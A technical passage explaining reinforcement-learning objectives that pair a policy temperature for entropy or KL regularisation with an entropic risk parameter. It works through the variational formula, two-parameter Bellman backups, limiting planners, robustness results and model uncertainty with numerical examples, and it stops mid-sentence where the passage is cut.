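# Objectives with separate temperatures for policy entropy and for return risk

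## Background: policy entropy, exponential risk and the formula behind both

Reinforcement learning and planning study an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may randomise its actions, and the same action may lead to different outcomes. Most objectives have a parameter for at most one of these sources of randomness. Some have both a policy temperature τ, which weights the randomness of the agent's actions, and a risk parameter β, which sets the agent's attitude to randomness in the outcomes. The two are easy to confuse because both come from the same formula, the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

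### Decision processes and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a) at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

The return is the sum of the rewards along one run of the process. When the process has no fixed end, the reward t steps ahead is usually weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below one. Even under a fixed policy, the return is random. The value V(s) is its expectation starting from state s, and Q(s,a) is its expectation when the agent also takes action a first. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) gives the textbook version for a finite number of steps.

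Computing the best value does not require comparing whole policies. It is enough to solve the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where the expectation runs over the next state. Applying the right-hand side to a current guess of V is a Bellman backup. Repeating the backup until the numbers stop moving gives the optimal values. The equation contains one operation over actions, the maximum, and one over outcomes, the expectation. The policy temperature softens the maximum and the risk parameter bends the expectation, and an objective can do both in the same backup.

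To illustrate both parameters, suppose an agent chooses once between a guaranteed return of 4 and a fair coin flip for a return of 10 or 0. The flip returns 5 on average, so an agent using the ordinary backup chooses it.

### The policy temperature

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches log N when N outcomes are equally likely. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions:

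KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average log ratio of p to q under p. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree.

Now suppose that the agent has a default way of acting, the reference policy ρ, and pays τ units of reward for every nat by which its actual policy departs from ρ. In a single state its problem becomes

max_π { Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ) } = τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ).

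The right-hand side is the soft value of the state. The Gibbs policy, π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ), achieves this value. It makes good actions more likely without ruling out the others. If ρ is uniform over N actions, the KL divergence of π from ρ equals log N − H(π), so penalizing it with weight τ is the same as adding a bonus of τ per nat of entropy, up to a constant.

If ρ is even between the two options in the example and τ = 1, the agent takes the coin flip with probability 0.73. Its average reward is 4.73, and subtracting the penalty of 0.11 for departing from ρ gives a soft value of 4.62. At τ = 0.1 the agent is almost certain to take the flip, while at τ = 10 the probability falls to 0.52, close to the default of 0.5. In general, the soft value approaches the maximum of Q as τ goes to zero and the average of Q under ρ as τ grows without limit.

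In *InFlow*, a method for scheduling water reservoirs, Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how much softening lowers the value. Translated from costs to rewards, the bound puts the soft value at most τ log N below the true maximum for a uniform reference over N actions. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the gap can grow to τ log N/(1 − γ). The entropy-bonus version omits the constant log N, so its soft value can exceed the maximum by up to the same amount. Two papers can therefore report different soft values for the same behaviour.

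Papers differ on why an agent should be penalized for departing from its prior. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) assumes an agent with limited capacity to deliberate, which can move only so many bits away from its prior habits. The inverse of τ measures how much it can deliberate. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into a search procedure. The agent draws candidates at random from ρ and accepts one of utility U with probability exp((U − U_max)/τ), where U_max is an aspiration level, typically the best attainable utility. The accepted candidates then follow the Gibbs policy. In a simulation with a million candidates, the number inspected before acceptance rose roughly in proportion to 1/τ, while the gain in utility tapered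 off.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, derive the same distribution using an older approach from statistics, the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committed distribution among all those with a given average. The common motive in reinforcement learning is more practical. An agent that keeps some randomness continues to try actions it might otherwise reject too early. All of these motives lead to the same mathematics, but they suggest different values of τ.

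### The risk parameter

Here the agent's action stays fixed and its return X is random. Economists describe attitudes to such gambles with a utility function u. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount c with u(c) = E[u(X)]. For the exponential utility u(x) = exp(βx)/β it comes out as

R_β(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

the entropic risk measure. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) credits it to Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. The utility is concave when β is negative, so the agent is risk-averse, and convex when β is positive, so the agent is risk-seeking. Jia (2026), in *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty*, identifies −β with the economists' coefficient of absolute risk aversion. As β goes to zero, R_β becomes the ordinary expectation. At minus infinity it becomes the worst possible outcome, and at plus infinity the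 best.

For small β there is a simpler reading. Expanding the exponential gives E[exp(βX)] = 1 + βE[X] + (β²/2)E[X²] + …. Taking the logarithm turns the second moment into a variance, and dividing by β leaves

R_β(X) = E[X] + (β/2) Var[X] + O(β²).

So a slightly risk-averse agent maximises the mean minus a small multiple of the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) cites this explicit trade-off as one reason to prefer the entropic measure to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of worst cases. Another reason it gives is that an agent using CVaR learns only from the tail of the data, while one using the entropic measure learns from every sample.

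The coin flip has mean 5 and variance 25. At β = −0.1 its certainty equivalent is 3.80, so the agent now prefers the sure 4. The expansion, mean plus (β/2) times variance, gives 3.75. At β = 0.1 the same flip is worth 6.20. The approximation breaks down once β times the spread of returns is no longer small. At β = −1 the true certainty equivalent is 0.69, but the expansion gives −7.5, which is lower than either possible outcome.

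The exponential is used instead of another curved utility because it permits a Bellman backup. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) lists two conditions that a way of aggregating uncertainty must meet for a backup to exist. Aggregating in two stages must give the same answer as aggregating at once, and a reward already known must pass through unchanged. The expectation meets both conditions. Among the certainty equivalents of curved utilities, only the exponential family meets the second when rewards are additive. The drawback is that the agent ignores its wealth when judging risk, so it treats the coin flip the same way whether it has already collected nothing or a thousand.

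Doubling every payoff does not double R_β, so the entropic measure is not what the risk literature calls coherent. β has units of one over reward, so a value that is mild in one environment can be extreme in another. τ has units of reward. To keep the same behaviour after doubling all rewards, a designer has to double τ and halve β. The product βτ does not change, which makes it the natural number for comparing the two parameters.

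### The variational formula

The soft value and the entropic risk measure have the same shape, and one identity accounts for both. Let q be a fixed distribution and X a quantity that depends on the outcome. Then

(1/β) log E_q[exp(βX)] = ext_p { E_p[X] − (1/β) KL(p‖q) },

where "ext" stands for the maximum over distributions p if β is positive and for the minimum if β is negative. The literature calls it the Donsker–Varadhan or Gibbs variational formula.

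The proof takes a few lines. Write Z = E_q[exp(βX)] and define the tilted distribution p_β = q exp(βX)/Z. By this definition, log(p_β/q) = βX − log Z. Splitting the log ratio of p to q at p_β gives, for any p,

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖p_β) + β E_p[X] − log Z.

Dividing by β and rearranging,

E_p[X] − (1/β) KL(p‖q) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p_β).

Only the last term depends on p, and the divergence in it is zero at p = p_β and positive everywhere else. The right-hand side therefore equals (1/β) log Z at p_β, which is its maximum when β is positive and its minimum when β is negative.

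This argument gives both the optimum and the exact gap between it and the value at any other p. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves the minimising case through the same gap, and *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the maximising case as an exact equality. The argument always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. With unbounded returns, E_q[exp(βX)] has to be finite, and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds a second integrability condition under which the tilted distribution attains the maximum. A heavy upper tail can thus make a risk-seeking objective infinite even when the mean return is finite.

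### One formula, two meanings

The formula gives the soft value when q is the reference policy, X is Q and β is replaced by 1/τ. The agent then draws its actions from the maximising p, so their observed frequencies would follow the Gibbs distribution. The KL term penalises the agent for departing from the reference policy.

To recover the entropic risk measure, let q be the distribution of outcomes under a known model. The distribution p is then hypothetical. For negative β, it is the pessimistic belief that minimizes the gamble's average under p plus a KL penalty of 1/|β| per nat. The agent values the gamble as if an opponent could change the odds, subject to that penalty. For positive β, the agent values the gamble as if it could change the odds itself, subject to the same penalty.

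The same two probabilities happen to appear in both parts of the example. At τ = 1 the agent chose between its options with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. At β = −0.1 the tilted belief about the coin puts 0.73 on losing and 0.27 on winning, although the coin itself is still fair. Both distributions have a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from an even split. The tilted average of the flip is 2.69 and the KL term adds 1.11, which gives the 3.80 found above. An observer would see the action probabilities in the agent's record, but could infer the tilted belief only from which gambles the agent declines.

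This also explains why the two parameters have different ranges. The agent chooses its actions for its own benefit, so the problem over actions is a maximization and τ is positive. The agent doesn't choose outcomes, so β can have either sign. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, cover both cases with a single exponent that runs from minus infinity (a minimum) through zero (an expectation) to plus infinity (a maximum). Among other interpretations, they take the exponent to reflect how much control the agent has over a variable. This unification is elegant, but interpreting risk-seeking as control needs care, because an agent with β = 0.1 values the coin flip at 6.20 and still receives only 5 on average.

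Affognon and colleagues use the formula in both roles within one reservoir model. They apply it over the water releases to smooth the problem numerically, and the algorithm lowers that temperature step by step to zero. They also apply it over the inflows, where the exponent stays and changes the policy. With β = −5 in the model's normalised units, the mean cost over 3,000 simulated trajectories rose by 4.6%, while the average cost in the worst tenth of cases fell by 11.2%. When they cut the dry-season inflow by 40%, the difference in mean cost was no longer statistically detectable, and the average cost in the worst tenth was still 11.5% lower. This is roughly what one would hope for from a pessimistic belief, which adds some cost in normal years but helps when the model is wrong.

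Jia draws the link to robust control, in which the agent guards against every outcome distribution within a fixed KL distance of its model. A suitable negative β also solves that problem, acting as the Lagrange multiplier for the distance limit. Which β is suitable depends on the problem, because a fixed β fixes the penalty per unit of KL distance, while the distance between the tilted belief and the model varies with the stakes.

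### Converting the symbols

The formula varies much less between papers than the notation does. *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) also uses costs instead of rewards. The table gives τ and β in terms of each paper's symbols.

| Source | Policy temperature τ | Risk parameter β | What α stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Braun | 1/β(x) at nodes where the agent acts | β(x) at chance nodes | Inverse temperature, the same for the whole tree |
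| Grau-Moya and colleagues | 1/α | β, applied to beliefs about the model | Inverse temperature of the policy |
| Enders and colleagues | α | β | Weight on the policy's entropy |
| Ito and Kashima | Fixed at 1 | −η | Order of the Rényi divergence, 1 + η |
| Jia | λ | ε | – |

The letter α is the easiest symbol to misread because its meaning varies between papers. Raising it makes the policy greedier in Grau-Moya and colleagues but more random in Enders and colleagues, who use a variant of soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards entropy. In Ito and Kashima, α is the order of a Rényi divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence at order one, and raising it makes the agent more risk-averse.

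Their η has the opposite sign to β because it multiplies costs, so a positive η penalises variable costs. At τ = 1 the conversion is η = −β, since the log-probability of the action has weight one in their objective. For any other temperature, one first divides the rewards by τ, and the conversion becomes η = −βτ.

Sign conventions also differ among papers that study only risk. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) treats β as risk tolerance, so negative values are risk-averse. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and takes positive β as risk-averse. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* also takes positive β as risk-averse, because it minimises costs. The vocabulary can mislead too, as when Granados and Pacheco use "soft-value functions" for the entropic risk of the return,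 with no penalty on the policy.

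## The Bellman backup with one parameter for actions and one for outcomes

In most planning problems, the agent acts, a random outcome follows, and the agent acts again. A backup with two parameters applies the log-average-exponential formula to both actions and outcomes, with a separate exponent for each. In 2012, Ortega and Braun derived a more general version for decision trees in which every node has its own exponent.

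### A temperature at every node

A node n in such a tree is a history of everything that has happened so far, and its children are the histories one step longer. Each move from n to a child m has a reward R(m|n) and a reference probability q(m|n), which is how often the move would happen if nobody intervened. Each node also has an inverse temperature κ(n), which can be positive, negative or zero. The objective is the expected reward along a path, minus a charge of 1/κ(n) for every nat by which the actual probabilities p(m|n) depart from the reference:

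E_p Σ { R(m|n) − (1/κ(n)) log [p(m|n)/q(m|n)] }.

Where κ(n) is negative, the charge changes sign and the problem at that node becomes a minimisation.

The solution starts at the leaves. The terms for the last step depend only on the last set of probabilities, so the variational formula solves that step by itself and gives each node there a value. Adding this value to the reward for reaching the node leaves a tree that is one step shorter. Repeating the procedure back to the root gives the generalised optimality equations,

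V(n) = (1/κ(n)) log Σ_m q(m|n) exp{ κ(n) [R(m|n) + V(m)] }.

The familiar operations are limits of this one. Write X_m for R(m|n) + V(m), and let M be the largest of these, at child m*. For positive κ the sum is at least q(m*) exp(κM) and at most exp(κM), so

M + (1/κ) log q(m*) ≤ V(n) ≤ M.

As κ grows, the lower bound rises to M and the node takes the maximum. Flipping the signs of κ and X gives the minimum as κ goes to minus infinity. Near κ = 0, the exponential is roughly 1 + κX, and the node takes the expectation under q. The lower bound also shows that the reference must give the best move some probability. If q(m*) is zero, that move gets no weight at any temperature.

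Game-playing programs use all three limits. Expectimax alternates maxima with expectations and suits an agent facing chance. Minimax alternates maxima with minima and suits two-player zero-sum games. Expectiminimax combines all three operations for games such as backgammon, which has both dice and an opponent. The ordinary Bellman equation is the case in which κ is infinite wherever the agent moves and zero wherever chance does.

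Ortega and Braun also interpret κ as an amount of effort. An agent that draws κ options and keeps the best one chooses each option with nearly its Gibbs probability, and they prove that the difference shrinks exponentially in κ. (For negative κ, the agent keeps the worst of |κ| draws.) This result is weaker than it looks, because for small κ the bound on the difference is above one and so excludes nothing, and for large κ both distributions concentrate on the same best option anyway. The units also don't match, since a number of draws has none and κ is in units of one over reward.

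### Actions and outcomes in turn

Now let the agent's nodes all have κ = 1/τ and the chance nodes all have κ = β. In a Markov decision process the equations become

V(s) = τ log Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ),

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βγV(s′))],

and the agent acts by the Gibbs policy for these values of Q. The discount factor is an addition to the original tree, and its position inside the exponential matters over long horizons.

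For example, an agent might face a single decision, with γ = 1, between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble with a reward of 0 or 2.4 with equal probability. The gamble's mean reward is 1.2. The reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.5. At β = −1, the chance step gives the gamble a value of −log[(1 + e^(−2.4))/2] = 0.606. The action step then gives the state a value of 0.5 log[(e^2 + e^1.213)/2] = 0.84. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of β.

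| β | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Value of the state | Average reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.606 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.058 | 0.89 | 1.77 | 1.18 |

The value of the state more than doubles from the first row to the last, while the average reward rises by about a tenth. Most of the change is in how the agent values the situation, and only a little is in what it earns. (The last row also has β = 1/τ, a special case in which the two parameters become one.)

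When one possible payoff rises slightly, the state's value rises at a rate equal to the probability that the agent picks the action leading to it, times the payoff's tilted probability. At β = −1 the agent gambles with probability 0.31 and the prize has a tilted probability of 0.083, so the rate for the prize is about 0.026. The agent actually wins the prize in 16% of runs. At β = 2 the rate is 0.885, although the agent wins only 45% of the time.

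Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a decision-theoretic reason to treat actions and outcomes differently. Standard expected-utility theory values a lottery at the weighted average of its parts, and an entropy bonus breaks this rule at every choice. Pitis keeps the rule for lotteries that the environment imposes and drops it where the agent chooses. For choices, he sets three conditions: the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the action disappeared, and better options never make the agent worse off. With three or more actions, these conditions imply the Gibbs policy and the soft value, and the entropy term becomes a premium for being the one who chooses. Pitis concedes that the condition on lost value is strong and that much of the result depends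 on it. His agent remains risk-neutral about chance. The two-parameter backup keeps his distinction between choice and chance but changes the averaging rule at the chance nodes.

The backup also does not apply β to the agent's own random choice of action, because the soft value, Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ), takes an ordinary average of Q over actions. The older recursion for entropic risk, which *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) sets out, applies the same exponential to actions and outcomes when it evaluates a random policy. Before the KL penalty, ordinary averaging over actions gives 0.877 for the first row of the table, and the older recursion gives 0.859. The gap is small here but grows with the differences between actions.

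As with the ordinary Bellman equation, repeating the backup converges to a unique solution if rewards are bounded and γ is below one. Raising every V(s′) by c raises every Q and every V(s) by γc, and raising only some of them never lowers any Q or V(s). Two guesses for V that differ by at most d therefore differ by at most γd after one backup. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this convergence for the soft backup with a KL penalty, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* solves the risk-sensitive backup by the same kind of iteration.

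Learning from samples is harder on the outcome side because, as Granados and Pacheco point out, the logarithm biases sample estimates. With a single sampled outcome, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so at β = −1 the estimates of the gamble's value average 1.2, the risk-neutral answer. With two samples they average 0.90, still well above the exact value of 0.606. This bias doesn't arise for a finite list of actions, because the agent can sum over all of them.

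### The corner cases

Taking either parameter to a limit gives a planner, usually one that already has a name. The last two columns show each planner applied to the safe-or-gamble example.

| τ | β | Planner | Value of the state | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | → 0 | Ordinary Bellman planner (Expectimax) | 1.20 | 1 |
| → 0 | → −∞ | Worst-case planner (Minimax) | 1.00 | 0 |
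| → 0 | → +∞ | Best-case planner, which treats chance as a friend | 2.40 | 1 |
| → 0 | −1 | Risk-sensitive planner of Howard and Matheson | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | → 0 | Soft, or entropy-regularised, planner | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | → −∞ | Soft worst-case planner | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | → +∞ | Soft best-case planner | 2.08 | 0.94 |

Ortega and colleagues draw a map of this kind with the two inverse temperatures as axes. It includes negative inverse temperatures for the agent, where the agent works against its own interest. As τ grows without limit, the agent follows ρ whatever β is, so risk aversion still lowers the state's value but no longer affects what the agent does there. In this limit, the state's value at β = −1 is 0.80, the plain average of 1 and 0.606.

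The worst case over all outcomes is usually too pessimistic to be useful, so recent methods limit how far the pessimistic model can differ from a reference model. *DR-SAC* (2025) alternates soft policy updates with evaluation under the worst transition distribution in a set around the estimated model. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) combines a soft maximum over actions with a worst case over a set of models. It proves that the combined backup converges and the soft values approach the hard ones as τ goes to zero.

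For a set of KL radius ε around the model, the robust-control case in which β acts as a Lagrange multiplier, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the worst-case mean explicitly. In the notation used here it is

max over β < 0 of { (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] − ε/|β| }.

The planner solves for β separately at each state and action. In the example, a radius of 0.407 nats gives β = −1 for the gamble. The robust value is then 0.20, far below the 0.606 for a fixed β = −1, because the fixed-β agent adds the KL term back and the fixed-radius agent does not. At a radius of log 2 (0.69 nats) or more, the worst belief puts all its probability on the zero payoff, which is the β = −∞ corner for this gamble.

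### How the policy temperature mutes risk preferences

Under the Gibbs policy, the log-odds of two actions a and b are

log [π(a)/π(b)] = log [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] + [Q(a) − Q(b)]/τ.

Replacing each Q by its small-β expansion, mean plus (β/2) times variance, gives for a uniform reference

log [π(a)/π(b)] ≈ [ (difference in mean) + (β/2)(difference in variance) ] / τ.

The gamble's mean is 0.2 above the safe payoff and its variance is 1.44. At β = −0.2, the approximation puts the log-odds of choosing the gamble at 0.112, and the exact value is 0.115. At β = −1, it overstates the agent's caution, giving −1.04 when the exact value is −0.79.

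Dividing by τ weakens the preference for a higher mean and the preference about variance in the same proportion, so the rate at which the agent trades one for the other stays at β/2 and the point of indifference doesn't move. At β ≈ −0.28 the gamble is worth exactly 1, and the agent chooses it half the time at any temperature. On either side of that point, τ determines how strongly the agent's preference affects its choices. At τ = 0.05, moving β from 0 to −1 cuts the probability of gambling from 0.98 to 0.0004, while at τ = 5 the same change cuts it only from 0.51 to 0.48.

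This limits how much risk aversion alone can reduce the probability of gambling. An infinitely risk-averse agent values the gamble at its worst payoff, 0, but at τ = 0.5 it still gambles 12% of the time. No β brings that probability below 1% unless τ is below about 0.22. A designer who needs the agent to almost always avoid an action has to lower τ or give the action less probability in the reference policy.

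In a sampling algorithm from Ortega and colleagues, which extends their accept-or-reject search to several steps, the product βτ determines how many outcomes in a row must pass a random test before the agent accepts an action. The agent draws a candidate action from ρ and then draws outcomes X of that action from the model. Each outcome passes with probability exp(β(X − U*)), where U* is at least as large as the best possible payoff. If β is positive and 1/(βτ) is a whole number, the agent accepts the action after that many consecutive passes. At τ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, it needs four passes. With U* = 2.4, the gamble passes four times in a row with probability 0.179 and the safe action with probability 0.061, so about 75% of the accepted actions are gambles, which matches the Gibbs policy without the agent computing any values. As β approaches zero, the required number of passes grows without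 limit, as expected, because a single outcome isn't enough to determine a mean.

### Risk in the agent's own future entropy

The risk parameter acts on V(s′), a soft value that includes the penalty the agent expects for later departures from its reference policy. If that penalty differs between possible next states, a risk-averse agent treats the difference as risk, even when the reward is certain.

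Suppose every state offers four actions and the reference policy is uniform. A good action gives a reward of 2 and ends the process. A bad action gives a reward of −100, so the agent never takes it in practice. The soft value of a state with k good actions is 2 − τ log(4/k). At τ = 0.5, this is 1.307 for one good action, 1.653 for two and 2 for four, although the agent collects a reward of 2 in each case.

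Now let it choose between two first moves. The steady move leads for certain to the state with two good actions. The uncertain move leads with equal chance to the state with one or the state with four. At β = 0 the moves tie at 1.653. At β = −1 the uncertain move is worth 1.595 and the agent takes it 47% of the time. At β = 2 it is worth 1.765 and the share is 56%. In general its value is

2 + (1/β) log [ (1 + 4^(−βτ))/2 ],

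so the number of actions enters through the power −βτ. As τ goes to zero the effect disappears and every state is worth 2.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the temperature is for. If τ sets a penalty on deliberation, the state with one good action really does incur a larger penalty, because picking the right action takes more effort, and an aversion to unpredictable penalties is reasonable. If τ is there only to keep the agent exploring, the risk adjustment includes a term that exists only to help training. It would then be better to apply β to the reward alone, though the simple backup would no longer work.

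The effect also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. A Gibbs policy with a uniform reference puts about 91% of its probability on the paraphrases. For the same reason, listing a good action several times raises a state's soft value without giving the agent anything new to do, and a nonzero β then treats reaching that state as a lucky outcome.

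The choice between a KL penalty and an entropy bonus also matters when the number of actions N varies from state to state. The two differ by τ log N, which then depends on the state. This difference changes the policy and, when β is nonzero, also counts as risk.

### Policy entropy as a substitute for risk aversion

Practitioners had often noticed that agents trained with an entropy bonus cope well with disturbances, which raised the hope that τ alone might make the second parameter unnecessary. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) gave the first formal account of that robustness in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

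Their first theorem concerns errors in the reward. For a given policy, expected reward plus entropy equals the lowest expected reward an adversary can cause by altering the reward function within a certain set. Up to a constant, the adversary lowers the reward of each action by τ log [π(a)/ρ(a)], which reduces the reward of actions the agent favours and increases the reward of those it neglects. In the safe-or-gamble example at β = 0, the adversary cuts the gamble's average payoff from 1.2 to 1.11 and raises the safe payoff from 1 to 1.11. Both then equal the soft value, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. This protects against errors in an action's estimated average payoff and does not depend on the spread of the gamble's payoffs.

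The second theorem concerns altered dynamics, which is closer to risk, but it has more conditions. It gives a lower bound on the worst-case objective for the original reward when the agent trains on a pessimistic version of that reward. The pessimistic version is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. Eysenbach and Levine observe that earlier work used the logarithm to make agents risk-averse, so part of the caution comes from the reward transformation. The next-state entropy term rewards the agent for entering unpredictable transitions, whereas a negative β makes it avoid them when the possible next states differ in value.

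Their experiments still show a benefit from the entropy bonus. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Agents with and without the bonus nearly always succeeded when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the agents with the bonus succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The benefit required a fairly large entropy coefficient.

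Later results are more mixed. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained ten models at each of five entropy coefficients and added noise to their observations. On the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, the damage from noise tended to fall as the coefficient rose. On a second system, the damage fell until the coefficient reached a threshold, then rose. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that the entropy bonus made training fail on some control tasks that need precise actions.

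Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on an empty grid and later added obstacles. Policy entropy helped with small scattered obstacles, but it did much worse than a bonus for visiting many different states when a large wall blocked the usual route. All of these tests change the environment or corrupt what the agent observes, so they do not measure how the agent handles bad luck in an environment it knows.

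Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any temperature, any tail fraction and any amount M, there is a decision process in which the entropy-regularised policy has a CVaR (its average return over that tail) lower by M than that of the policy that maximises expected return.

The construction needs only two branches. One gives a fixed return. The other has a slightly lower mean return and a small chance of disaster. The unregularised agent always takes the fixed return. For any temperature, the gap in means can be made small enough that the regularised agent chooses each branch about half the time. Making the disaster worse and raising the risky branch's other return to compensate keeps its mean the same but lowers the tail without limit.

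For instance, suppose the fixed branch returns 1 and the risky one returns −99 with probability 0.1 and 12.11 otherwise, for a mean of 0.999. At τ = 0.5, the regularised agent takes the risky branch 49.95% of the time and receives −99 in about 5% of runs. The worst 10% of its runs average about −49, compared with 1 for the unregularised agent.

The theorem shows that entropy can make the tail worse, not that it generally does. Entropy spreads choices over actions with similar means and ignores their variance, so its effect on the tail depends on whether the safe action has the slightly higher or slightly lower mean. If the risky branch had a mean of 1.001, the unregularised agent would take it every time and the worst tenth of its returns would average −99, while the regularised agent's would stay near −49. Reversing the construction in this way can make entropy improve the tail by any amount.

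A companion theorem by Ashlag and colleagues shows that any term that turns the ordinary return into the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics must depend on the reward, not only on the policy and the nominal dynamics. If the reward is the same constant everywhere, altering the dynamics doesn't change the return, so a term that ignores the reward would have to be zero for every policy and every dynamics. Policy entropy doesn't depend on the reward, so a different entropy bonus would not help. The entropic risk measure does depend on it, because it acts on the values of the next states.

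A small negative β is enough to make the agent avoid the risky branch in the counterexample. At β = −0.01 and the same τ = 0.5, that branch is worth −6.4 and the agent takes it less than once in a million decisions. In the safe-or-gamble example, the same β lowers the gamble's value only from 1.2 to 1.193, and the agent still gambles about 60% of the time.

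## Uncertainty about the model as the second parameter's target

When β acts at chance nodes, the backup treats the transition probabilities as known. Usually the agent has to estimate them, so a bad result can come from bad luck or from a wrong estimate. Transition risk, often called aleatory uncertainty, is due to luck and remains however much data the agent collects. Data can remove model uncertainty, often called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the environment's parameters. Ashlag and colleagues assign transition risk to risk-averse reinforcement learning and model uncertainty to robust reinforcement learning.

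A second KL penalty can target either return risk or uncertainty about the model, so the two objectives look almost the same when written out. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) puts one KL term on the policy and another, with its own weight, on the gap between artificial transition probabilities and the true ones. The true system is known, and solving the problem gives the chance-node backup with costs in place of rewards. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2016) also weight two KL terms separately, but their second term compares two beliefs about transition probabilities that the agent does not know.

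### Two coins

Suppose the agent again chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 2.4 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The gamble has two versions, each with its own coin. In the first, the agent knows that the coin is fair. In the second, the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers these equally likely. The agent's probability of heads is one half in both versions, so a risk-neutral agent values each gamble at 1.2.

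If β = −1 now applies only to the beliefs, the agent first averages over chance within each model and then takes the entropic risk measure across models. The fair coin has only one model, with an average of 1.2, so β has no effect. For the second coin, the two models average 2.4 and 0, and the entropic risk measure is 0.606. At τ = 0.5 with a uniform reference policy, the agent gambles on the fair coin 60% of the time and on the second coin 31% of the time.

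The table gives the value of each gamble when β = −1 acts in different places.

| Where β acts | Fair coin | Two-headed or two-tailed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| On beliefs about the model | 1.2 | 0.606 |
| On chance within each model | 0.606 | 1.2 |
| On both | 0.606 | 0.606 |

In the last row the agent can no longer tell the coins apart. With the same exponent in both layers, the inner logarithm cancels the outer exponential:

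(1/β) log E_models[ exp( β · (1/β) log E_chance[exp(βX)] ) ] = (1/β) log E_models E_chance[exp(βX)].

The right-hand side depends only on the average model. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) prove the same in *RASR* for whole decision processes in which the environment draws new transition probabilities at every step. Their objective, which is averse to both kinds of uncertainty, reduces to ordinary risk aversion under the posterior mean.

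Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the same exponential utility and sign convention as here and compare two criteria. The first averages the utility of the return over chance and over models. They describe it as sensitive to chance alone, but by the cancellation above it is sensitive to both, and it gives both coins a value of 0.606. The second averages the return within each model before applying the utility, so it belongs in the table's second row.

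Whether an agent should distinguish the coins at all is disputable. Under expected-utility theory it has no reason to, since both gambles offer the same prize at the same odds. The argument for distinguishing them is that the second coin's probability of one half is less trustworthy, because it comes from a belief that may rest on a bad prior or a wrong likelihood, while the fair coin's is a known property of the coin. Grau-Moya and colleagues give this kind of misspecification as their reason for letting the agent depart from its own posterior.

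### The objective and its backup

Let θ be the list of probabilities with which action a in state s leads to each possible next state. The agent's belief about it, normally a Bayesian posterior, is μ(θ|s,a). The agent plans with a biased belief ψ(θ|s,a) instead. The full objective of Grau-Moya and colleagues, in the notation used here, is

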